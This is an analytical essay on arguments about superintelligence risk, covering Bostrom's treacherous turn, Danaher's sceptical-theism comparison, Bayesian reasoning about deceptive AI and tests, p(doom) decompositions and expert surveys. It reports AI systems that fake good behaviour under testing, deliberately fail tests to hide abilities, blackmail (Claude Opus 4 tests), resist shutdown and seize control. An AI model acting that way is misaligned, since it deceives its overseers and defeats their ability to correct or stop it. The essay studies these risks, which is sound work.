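*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagines a future in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians, but such accidents become rarer as engineers make the systems smarter. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage, and it behaves better as it gets smarter. They let it out, and once it is strong enough, it turns on them. The trend was real, but it held only while the AI was too weak to gain anything by behaving badly.

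*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to Shakespeare's King Lear, who asked his three daughters how much they loved him before he divided his kingdom. The two elder daughters made grand speeches, then stopped pretending once they had the land. All three knew what Lear wanted to hear and what they would get for saying it. His test was worse than useless, because the youngest daughter, who did love him, refused to flatter him and got nothing.

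Bostrom warns against thinking of the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might let its makers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. It might also deliberately malfunction in a way that gave the engineers false confidence in the next system. And the turn needn't begin with deception. An AI whose goal was to make its sponsor happy might sincerely try to please the sponsor for years, and so pass any lie detector test, until it was clever enough to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

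### Danaher's comparison

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's argument to sceptical theism. Some critics wanted to keep an AI in a sandbox, test it repeatedly, and release it if it behaved well. They inferred what the AI was like from how it seemed, as Rowe had done with the fawn's death. Bostrom, like the sceptical theists, rejects this inference because our minds are limited and the other mind is superior.

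Danaher admits three differences between sceptical theism and Bostrom's argument. Believers think God has the greatest possible intelligence and power, whereas an AI would only have much more than we do. They also think God created the universe, so everything in it is evidence about him, which isn't true of an AI. The sceptical theist rejects an inference from something that looks bad, whereas Bostrom rejects one from something that looks good. Danaher also grants that the doubt would do less damage in Bostrom's case, since it affects only our dealings with AI, while belief in God affects almost everything else a believer thinks.

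Danaher still expects the damage to be considerable. Bostrom suggests that an AI might hide its abilities by deliberately failing hard tests. If so, Danaher writes, Google's self-driving car or Watson, the IBM program that won *Jeopardy!*, might already be dangerous and biding its time.

Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. The first is that an idea which commits us to such suspicions is absurd, so we should drop or revise it and go on trusting careful tests. He compares the idea to Hume's argument that no number of past sunrises can prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which people rightly ignore in everyday life. The second is that if Bostrom is right to consider such possibilities, we should worry far more than he does and shut down all AI research. We couldn't even be sure that an AI's apparent benefits were good for us in the long run. Danaher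 thinks the difference about creation supports this conclusion, because we learn much less about an AI from a few tests in an artificial setting than we would learn about a creator from the whole universe.

The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the argument. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction from experience, whereas the treacherous turn gives a specific reason to distrust a specific sample, because the AI could gain by making the sample misleading. Volkswagen's diesel cars misled regulators in a similar way. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators responded by testing cars on the road, rather than dismissing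 tests as worthless or banning cars.

The suspicion about Watson is also easy to dismiss, because Watson was built to answer quiz questions and, like Deep Blue, had no way to represent the engineers who might switch it off. Suspicion becomes reasonable when a system can plan and can tell when people are testing it. Researchers now have some evidence of this, which makes the idea harder to call outlandish than it was in 2015. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often in runs where it stated that the situation was real.

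Danaher's list also leaves out a difference that makes an AI easier to know than God. Researchers can run thousands of copies of an AI, choose the situations they face, and read their written reasoning. These methods may fail against a superintelligence, but they give people much more evidence than a single body of past behaviour.

### What a good test result is worth

Danaher ends by asking how plausible a scenario has to be before it should count in this debate. A more useful question is how likely a test result would be if the AI were safe, and how likely it would be if the AI were deceptive. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

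Suppose you think an AI is equally likely to be safe or deceptive. A safe AI behaves well in 99% of tests and occasionally makes a mistake. A deceptive one behaves well in 90%, because it sometimes slips or fails to recognise a test. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the AI is safe after one good result is

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.52.

After one bad result, it is

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09.

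The good result moves your confidence in the AI from 50% to 52%, and the bad one moves it from 50% to 9%. The same rule gave both answers, though the difference may look like prejudice against the AI. A good result is weak evidence because both kinds of AI usually produce one, whereas a deceptive AI is ten times as likely to produce a bad one. Before running the test, you should expect a good result 94.5% of the time and a bad one 5.5% of the time. Weighted by these chances, the two answers average exactly 50% before rounding, so the test isn't biased toward alarm either.

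The critics are right to object to the claim that good behaviour is no evidence of safety. That would be true only if deceptive AIs behaved well exactly as often as safe ones. They would then also behave badly exactly as often, so bad behaviour would be no evidence of deception. Anyone who treats a bad result as evidence of deception has to treat a good result as some evidence of safety.

The arithmetic also undermines the more alarming of Danaher's conclusions. At worst, the treacherous turn makes a good test result worthless, which leaves you as worried as you were before the test. A good result should worry you more only if deceptive AIs do better in the test than safe ones, as the flattering daughters did with Lear. So someone who gave deception a 5% chance before any tests has no reason to raise that number just because an AI could be deceiving them. Arguing that the AI probably is deceiving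 them requires evidence about how training shapes its aims.

One might hope that many weak results would add up to a strong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how evidence of one type can stop counting. The first sunrise and sunset rule out the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun while always keeping the same side toward it. Later ones do nothing to refute the theory that the Earth also spins. Similarly, suppose that half of the deceptive AIs are careless and behave well in 81% of tests, while the other half are careful and behave well in 99%. The average is still 90%, but a long series of good results now has a different effect:

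| Good results in a row | Belief in safety if every deceptive AI behaves well in 90% of tests | Belief in safety if half are careful and half careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 72% | 64% |
| 20 | 87% | 66% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 67% |

In the last column, the tests gradually eliminate the careless AIs but can't distinguish the careful ones from the safe ones, so your belief in safety never rises above two-thirds. To raise it further, you would need a different kind of test, such as one the AI couldn't recognise as a test, or an examination of its internal workings.

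Bostrom expects that a smart enough AI would disguise its internal workings too. It might, but how often it succeeded would depend on the method and the AI. Anyone who answers every proposed test by saying that a smarter AI would fool the testers is assuming a success rate of nearly 100% each time without giving evidence.

### Asking the same of both sides

People who warn about superintelligence also need a principled distinction of the kind Lovering asked for. For instrumental goals, the distinction is that they are useful for almost any aim. But Yampolskiy, who calls these goals universal, adds that they may all reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. He says this drive might produce "superconsciousness" and make the agent even less predictable. If its behaviour could change that much, it is hard to see why its instrumental goals would be certain to stay the same.

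Bostrom's argument has a similar difficulty. He calls it hubristic to suppose that we could anticipate all of an advanced AI's strategic considerations, and some of those considerations might stop it from turning on people. For example, an AI that could never be sure it had left the sandbox might keep behaving well indefinitely.

Critics who say the future is unknowable and then recommend going ahead are making forecasts too. Cowen, for instance, expects immense benefits from AI. If we can't foresee the medium- and long-term effects of a radical technology, we can't foresee that they will be good. Recommending going ahead also implies a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that, compared with holding off, going ahead gains 10 units if AI turns out well and loses 100 units if it ends in catastrophe. Going ahead is then the better choice only if the probability of catastrophe is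 below 10/110, or about 9%. Anyone who recommends it on those terms is committed to a probability below that, even if they refuse to give a number. Cowen's claim that AI is coming anyway would change the comparison, but it is also a forecast, about what governments and companies will do.

Sceptical theists face a similar problem about action. Their critics imagine someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree. If God might have an unknown reason for allowing the child's suffering, it isn't clear that a sceptical theist should untie the child. Some reply that nobody knows all the consequences of any action, and that we still have to act on the reasons we can see. This is sensible, but in the case of AI, those reasons include reasons to expect danger as well as benefits, so a person who acts only on the benefits is as selective as a believer who doubts only the evidence against God.

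Many arguments about AI are hard to check for this because speakers leave out some premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. By its count, 76% of 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated 95% of their forecasts but left out about a third of their claims about causes. These figures are approximate because the models had to infer the missing premises, though two people checked a sample. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

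Both sides in that study relied on claims about future AIs. Yampolskiy argued that permanently controlling a superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that people's AI assistants would protect them from manipulation by other AIs, and that breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. LeCun could consistently argue this because he didn't claim ignorance, but someone who says that nobody can predict how smarter AIs would behave can't use his argument.

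### Questions for an argument from ignorance

These questions help to detect selective doubt, whether the speaker is predicting disaster or telling people not to worry.

- Which other predictions about the same AI does the speaker still make, and why does the doubt not apply to them? "It depends on chemistry" is a good answer. "That one is obvious" is not.
- How likely would the evidence be if the speaker were wrong? The doctor who inspected the needle never asked this.
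- What result would change the speaker's mind? If a good test result would mean nothing to them and a bad one would confirm their fears, ask how often they think a deceptive AI would fail the test. Optimists who dismiss every bad result as an artificial set-up should say what kind of test they would accept.
- Could the unknown considerations help the other side just as much? Unforeseen weapons and unforeseen reasons for restraint are both possible, and a speaker who mentions only one of them should explain why it is more likely.
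- What probability does the speaker's advice depend on? Someone who recommends going ahead, or stopping, needs the risk to be on one side of some threshold, and should be able to say roughly where the threshold is and why they think the risk is on that side of it.

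## Combining the judgements into one estimate

For a superintelligence to cause the disaster that people warn about, it has to be able to win, try to take control, and have aims that are bad for people. The probability that all three hold is a product:

P(disaster) = P(could win) × P(tries, given that it could win) × P(harmful aims, given that it took control)

In this invented example, a worried reader chooses 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to about 0.53. A sceptic chooses 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.018. They give similar probabilities that the AI could win, so almost all of the gap between their estimates comes from the goals they expect it to have.

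The symmetric-ignorance objection tells both of them to be less sure. This is what happens when they replace a judgement with even odds:

| Judgement set to 0.5 | Worried reader | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.018 |
| Could win | 0.28 | 0.010 |
| Tries to take control | 0.33 | 0.045 |
| Harmful aims | 0.38 | 0.090 |
| All three | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Doubting any single judgement leaves the worried reader at 0.28 or higher. Doubting all three brings them down to 0.125, but it also raises the sceptic's estimate about sevenfold. A sceptic who appeals to ignorance therefore has to explain why it doesn't apply to their own 0.2 and 0.1. (The 0.125 isn't a neutral answer either, since it depends on having split the question into three parts.)

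### Making each judgement depend on the last

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. In a discussion under Langosco's *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023), titotal, who played the odds games against Stockfish, explains this with a triathlon. A competitor has a 95% chance of finishing the swim, a 96% chance of finishing the cycling after finishing the swim, and a 99% chance of finishing the run after finishing both. The chance of completing the race is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 90%. The stages are correlated, because a fit person finds all of them easier, but the conditional probabilities already account for this.

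Ignoring the conditions can change the estimate substantially. Suppose AIs with harmful aims are five times as likely to seize control as other AIs. A 45% chance that an AI has harmful aims then rises to about 80% given that it has seized control. If the chance of trying is 0.5 and the chance of winning is 0.9, the product is 0.36, but someone who uses 45% instead of 80% gets 0.20.

A superintelligence would probably know much better than we do whether it could win. If so, a reader who lowers "could win" to 0.5 can leave "tries" at 0.8, because the 0.5 means that the AI could win in half the cases the reader considers possible, and would know it in those cases. If the AI were as unsure as the reader, its even chance of winning would give it less reason to try. "Tries" might then fall to 0.3, and the worried reader's estimate would be about 0.1 instead of 0.28.

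The same multiplication works with ranges. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a superintelligence could win, and thinks there is a 30% to 80% chance that it has lasting goals of its own. They guess that it would try to take control 60% of the time with such goals and 10% of the time without them. They start with a 20% to 70% chance that its aims are harmful, and the fivefold update raises this to between 56% and 92% after a takeover. Their estimate of disaster then runs from about one in eight to about two in five. The inputs are rough, but they are close to what the evidence on stable aims, power-seeking and harm supports. Uncertainty about lasting goals contributes most to the range.

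All these estimates assume that somebody builds a superintelligence. To estimate the risk by some date, a reader also has to multiply by the chance that somebody builds one by then. If that chance is 60%, the worried reader's 0.53 falls to 0.32. Langosco and titotal agreed that the probabilities should be multiplied but doubted different steps. Langosco was least sure that anyone would build an AI far beyond human ability in the next 30 years or so, but titotal thought this was probably the most likely step and that an AI defeating humanity was "vastly unlikely".

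### Doubting the whole model

A reader can accept every figure and still suspect that the whole approach is wrong. They then need a fallback estimate, the probability they would hold if their detailed reasoning turned out to be worthless. If they put trust *t* in a model that gives probability *m*, and their fallback is *f*, their overall estimate is the weighted average *t* × *m* + (1 − *t*) × *f*.

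| Fallback | Model gives 0.99, 80% trust | Model gives 0.99, 10% trust | Model gives 0.018, 80% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

If someone has 80% trust in a model that gives 99%, their estimate can't fall below 79%, whatever their fallback. To bring them down to 10%, a critic has to show that the model deserves no more than about 10% trust and that the fallback should be very low. Saying that the future is hard to predict doesn't show either.

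Self-doubt makes a bigger relative difference to the sceptic in the last column. With a fallback of 0.5, their estimate is 0.11, and 0.10 of that comes from the one-in-five chance that their reasoning is worthless. So two people can distrust their models equally and still move in opposite directions, because they disagree about the fallback, which depends on things like the choice of base rate.

### Whether surprises would be bad

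Langosco's post defends a high fallback by contrasting two kinds of undertaking. Modern aviation is a "default-success" case, because accidents are rare and usually need several separate failures at once, such as bad weather, poor communication and a pilot who skips the checklist. A new computer program is a "default-failure" case. It usually crashes the first time, and fixing one bug doesn't help much because the next is enough to crash it again. Langosco expects default failure when people attempt something for the first time or when a competent adversary is trying to break what they have made, and thinks both conditions apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do.

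In the post's hypothetical example, Alice thinks AGI will probably lead to a takeover or extinction, and Bob calls her overconfident because people are bad at predicting new technology. Langosco had seen someone who put the probability at 0.5% use Bob's argument against someone who put it at about 10%, and someone at 10% use it against someone at 90%. Since the argument was used both against an estimate of 10% and in support of one, it can't determine the right probability.

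According to Langosco, Alice's uncertainty needn't make her more hopeful, because a system is harder to make safe when you don't understand it. If a company's head of software security thinks the system is almost certainly insecure, nobody should be reassured to hear that the head of security doesn't fully understand it. Similarly, safety plans for the first AGI depend on assumptions about what it can do, and will probably fail if those assumptions are wrong.

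Langosco then sketches how someone might reach 90%, without endorsing the exact numbers. Nearly every scenario they can imagine ends in extinction, so their model gives 99%. The model is almost certainly wrong, but "almost all surprises are bad", so allowing for error doesn't lower the estimate much. There could be good surprises, though. Regulation might delay AGI by ten years, or researchers might get much better at reading what happens inside AI systems and so produce convincing demonstrations of the danger. Each is unlikely, but together they might add up to 10%, which lowers the estimate to 90%.

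Almost all of that 90% comes from the fallback estimate in the weighted average. If "almost certainly wrong" means 10% trust in the model, the model contributes only about 10 of the 90 percentage points. The fallback estimate, which gets the other 90% of the weight, has to be about 89% to supply the rest.

Langosco also says that 90% isn't much harder to reach than 10%, because the starting point for a new technology is close to zero. This is true if the arguments are sound evidence. Going from one in a million to 10% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 110,000, and going from 10% to 90% takes only a further factor of 81. But if the worry is that the arguments might be worthless, the weighted average is the better guide. If the model gives 0.99 and the fallback gives 0.01, a person needs about 9% trust in the model to reach 10%, and about 91% trust to reach 90%.

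Readers of *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* on the forum LessWrong objected to the high fallback estimate. One commenter couldn't see how to get default failure without a model, specifically the disputed model in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random goal. Langosco replied that nobody should assume default failure without a model, and later agreed that the post on its own shouldn't convince a sceptic. This is a serious concession, because the fallback is supposed to be what remains when the model fails, so it can't rest on "surprises are bad" if that is a conclusion of the model.

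Some of the argument survives, because people often fail when they try something new, whatever an AI's goals are. But a program that crashes on its first run usually harms nobody, and Langosco says that after many rounds of testing, software can become a case where success is the default. So it matters a lot whether people would get several tries with a superintelligence. According to Quirk, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they would not, because engineers can test their ideas only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. In this respect an AI is like a space probe, which nobody can test in exactly the conditions it will meet or bring back for repairs.

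Another LessWrong commenter doubted that there would be a single leap like this. If AGI grew out of language models that reason in ordinary words, people could read the reasoning, correct the system and try again. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this, since investigators learned what the agents were after by reading their reasoning. But those agents weren't powerful enough to stop anyone from investigating them.

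Optimists can also have a badly supported fallback. One commenter relied on the good record of technologies made for profit. Like using the base rate for inventions, this assumes that a superintelligence would be just another product.

### How sure anyone can reasonably be

Because the probabilities of the three judgements are multiplied, a person who is 95% sure of disaster has to be about 98.3% sure of each judgement on average, and someone who is 99% sure has to be about 99.7% sure of each. titotal, who divides the question into four steps, points out that even 90% requires about 97% for each step, and doesn't think the people who give such estimates have nearly enough evidence for that. The clearest problem is the evidence on harmful aims, which is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

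*Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* is a post by an Anthropic employee who describes their views on alignment as similar to Soares's. One of the main differences they give is that they don't think there is enough evidence to predict confidently how hard the future problems will be.

One good reply from a confident person is that 90% is less extreme than it sounds. Langosco notes that a well-calibrated person often changes their mind about things they consider 90% likely. He adds that people who were about 90% sure in February 2020 that covid would be a disaster were right, though they usually got the details wrong. But people had seen many epidemics before 2020, and this reply doesn't help someone at 99%, who should expect to be wrong only one time in a hundred.

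The other reply is that people might build many superintelligences, and it takes only one to cause a disaster, so a person could reach a high estimate without being very sure of any step. This argument works only if people learn little from the first few and the well-behaved ones don't stop a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that they have a record of getting easy calls right. Quirk lists the forecasts that their book treats as easy. One is human extinction by superhuman AI. Two others, which people could have made decades ago, are that future chess programs wouldn't throw away their queens and that a superintelligence would be able to predict how some proteins fold. Those two concern what AIs would be able to do, so they give much more support to the claim that a superintelligence could win than to claims about what it would want.

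People who put the risk near zero need just as much certainty. Someone who accepts that a superintelligence could very probably win, but still puts the risk at one in a thousand, needs to assume something like a 3% chance that it would try and a 4% chance that its aims would be harmful. Current models still sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down, so a figure as low as 3% would be hard to justify.

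### What the experts' estimates add

Someone who distrusts their own reasoning might rely instead on what other informed people think. The best-known surveys are of AI researchers and come from AI Impacts, a research group whose *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In one question, researchers estimate how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the researchers' 2023 answers with those of an audience at Harvard. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the fourth round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026.

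The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked a panel of AI experts about a narrower outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The survey asked them to assume either rapid progress, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, or slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant by then.

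| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | The same, with slightly different wording | About 50% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | The same | 2% |

The medians don't show how widely estimates vary. In the 2024 round the mean was 18.3%, and about a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of 46% from Christiano, more than 95% from Yudkowsky and 99.9% from Yampolskiy, while LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero. Some of the variation arises because people are answering different questions. Many give no time frame, and they don't all mean the same thing by "doom". The meaning of "catastrophic" varies too.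 In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

There are also reasons to distrust the researchers' figures. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round for the way it framed the question. Wording does affect the answers. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2024 round gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. If experts' answers to two such similar questions can differ by 56 years, a difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean much.

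Many of the answers may themselves be fallback estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to basic AI safety ideas. A researcher who has never worked through the arguments about power-seeking presumably answers from a general impression of how technology tends to turn out. The median is therefore less useful as a check on those arguments, though it could still be a reasonable fallback for someone else.

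Nobody should be reassured by how often 10% turns up. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median of 10%, with nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much of the same writing, including the surveys, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones. Human forecasters disagree much more, with a roughly tenfold difference between the estimates of domain experts and those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

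*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that apparently nobody has yet asked experts for probabilities of the separate steps. This is a large gap, because two experts who both say 10% could disagree widely about the steps. One might think a superintelligence would almost certainly win but rarely try (0.95 × 0.15 × 0.7), and the other that it would usually try but rarely win (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6). They would disagree about which precautions matter, and different evidence would change their minds.

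Some recent warnings are more urgent than the surveys. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher gives this estimate for the next ten years. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

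### What the estimate means for action

Tarsney thinks the precise probabilities in a sense don't matter, since an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". The chance of disaster would be lower, at 0.33 with the worried reader's other two figures and 0.045 with the sceptic's. Both are high for an event that might kill everyone. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument, partly because aligning AI might turn out not to be hard.

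Quirk goes further and says we shouldn't build a superintelligence whether the probability of disaster is 10%, 50% or 90%. But the benefits are uncertain too, and could be enormous. If the choice were between building now and never building, building would be better whenever the ratio of the benefit of success to the loss from disaster was greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of disaster. That threshold is one-ninth at 10%, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%. Quirk is therefore right for anyone who values the benefits at less than a ninth of the loss. Someone who expects AI to end most disease and prevent other catastrophes might value them more highly, and for that person the difference between 10% and 50% could change the decision.

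Many experts expect large benefits. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and about 29% expected it to be bad. The sample is too small to show much about the field. Nearly 40% also wanted companies to slow down developing the most advanced systems. Someone can expect AI to be good and still want this, because slowing down postpones most of the benefits without giving them up.

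Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm and a ten-year delay would lose 2 units in postponed benefits. The delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than two percentage points. A reader who puts the risk at 41% needs the ten years to remove only about a twentieth of it, and a reader at one in eight needs them to remove about a sixth. The sceptic at 1.8% should reject the delay, because even removing all of the risk wouldn't make up for the lost benefits. If the delay lost 10 units, perhaps because AI would have prevented other disasters in the meantime, the reader at one in eight would need it to remove four-fifths of the risk. A delay removes risk only if people use the time to make AI safer and their rivals wait as well.

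Multiplying the figures also helps people choose how to use the time. Halving any one of the worried reader's three figures lowers the estimate from 0.53 to 0.27. People could do this by keeping AIs away from the resources they would need to win, giving them less reason to seek control, or improving their aims. Cutting all three figures by a quarter lowers the estimate slightly more, to 0.22. People can start before settling which judgement is the least certain, and the figure that is easiest to lower may come from a judgement they already feel sure about.
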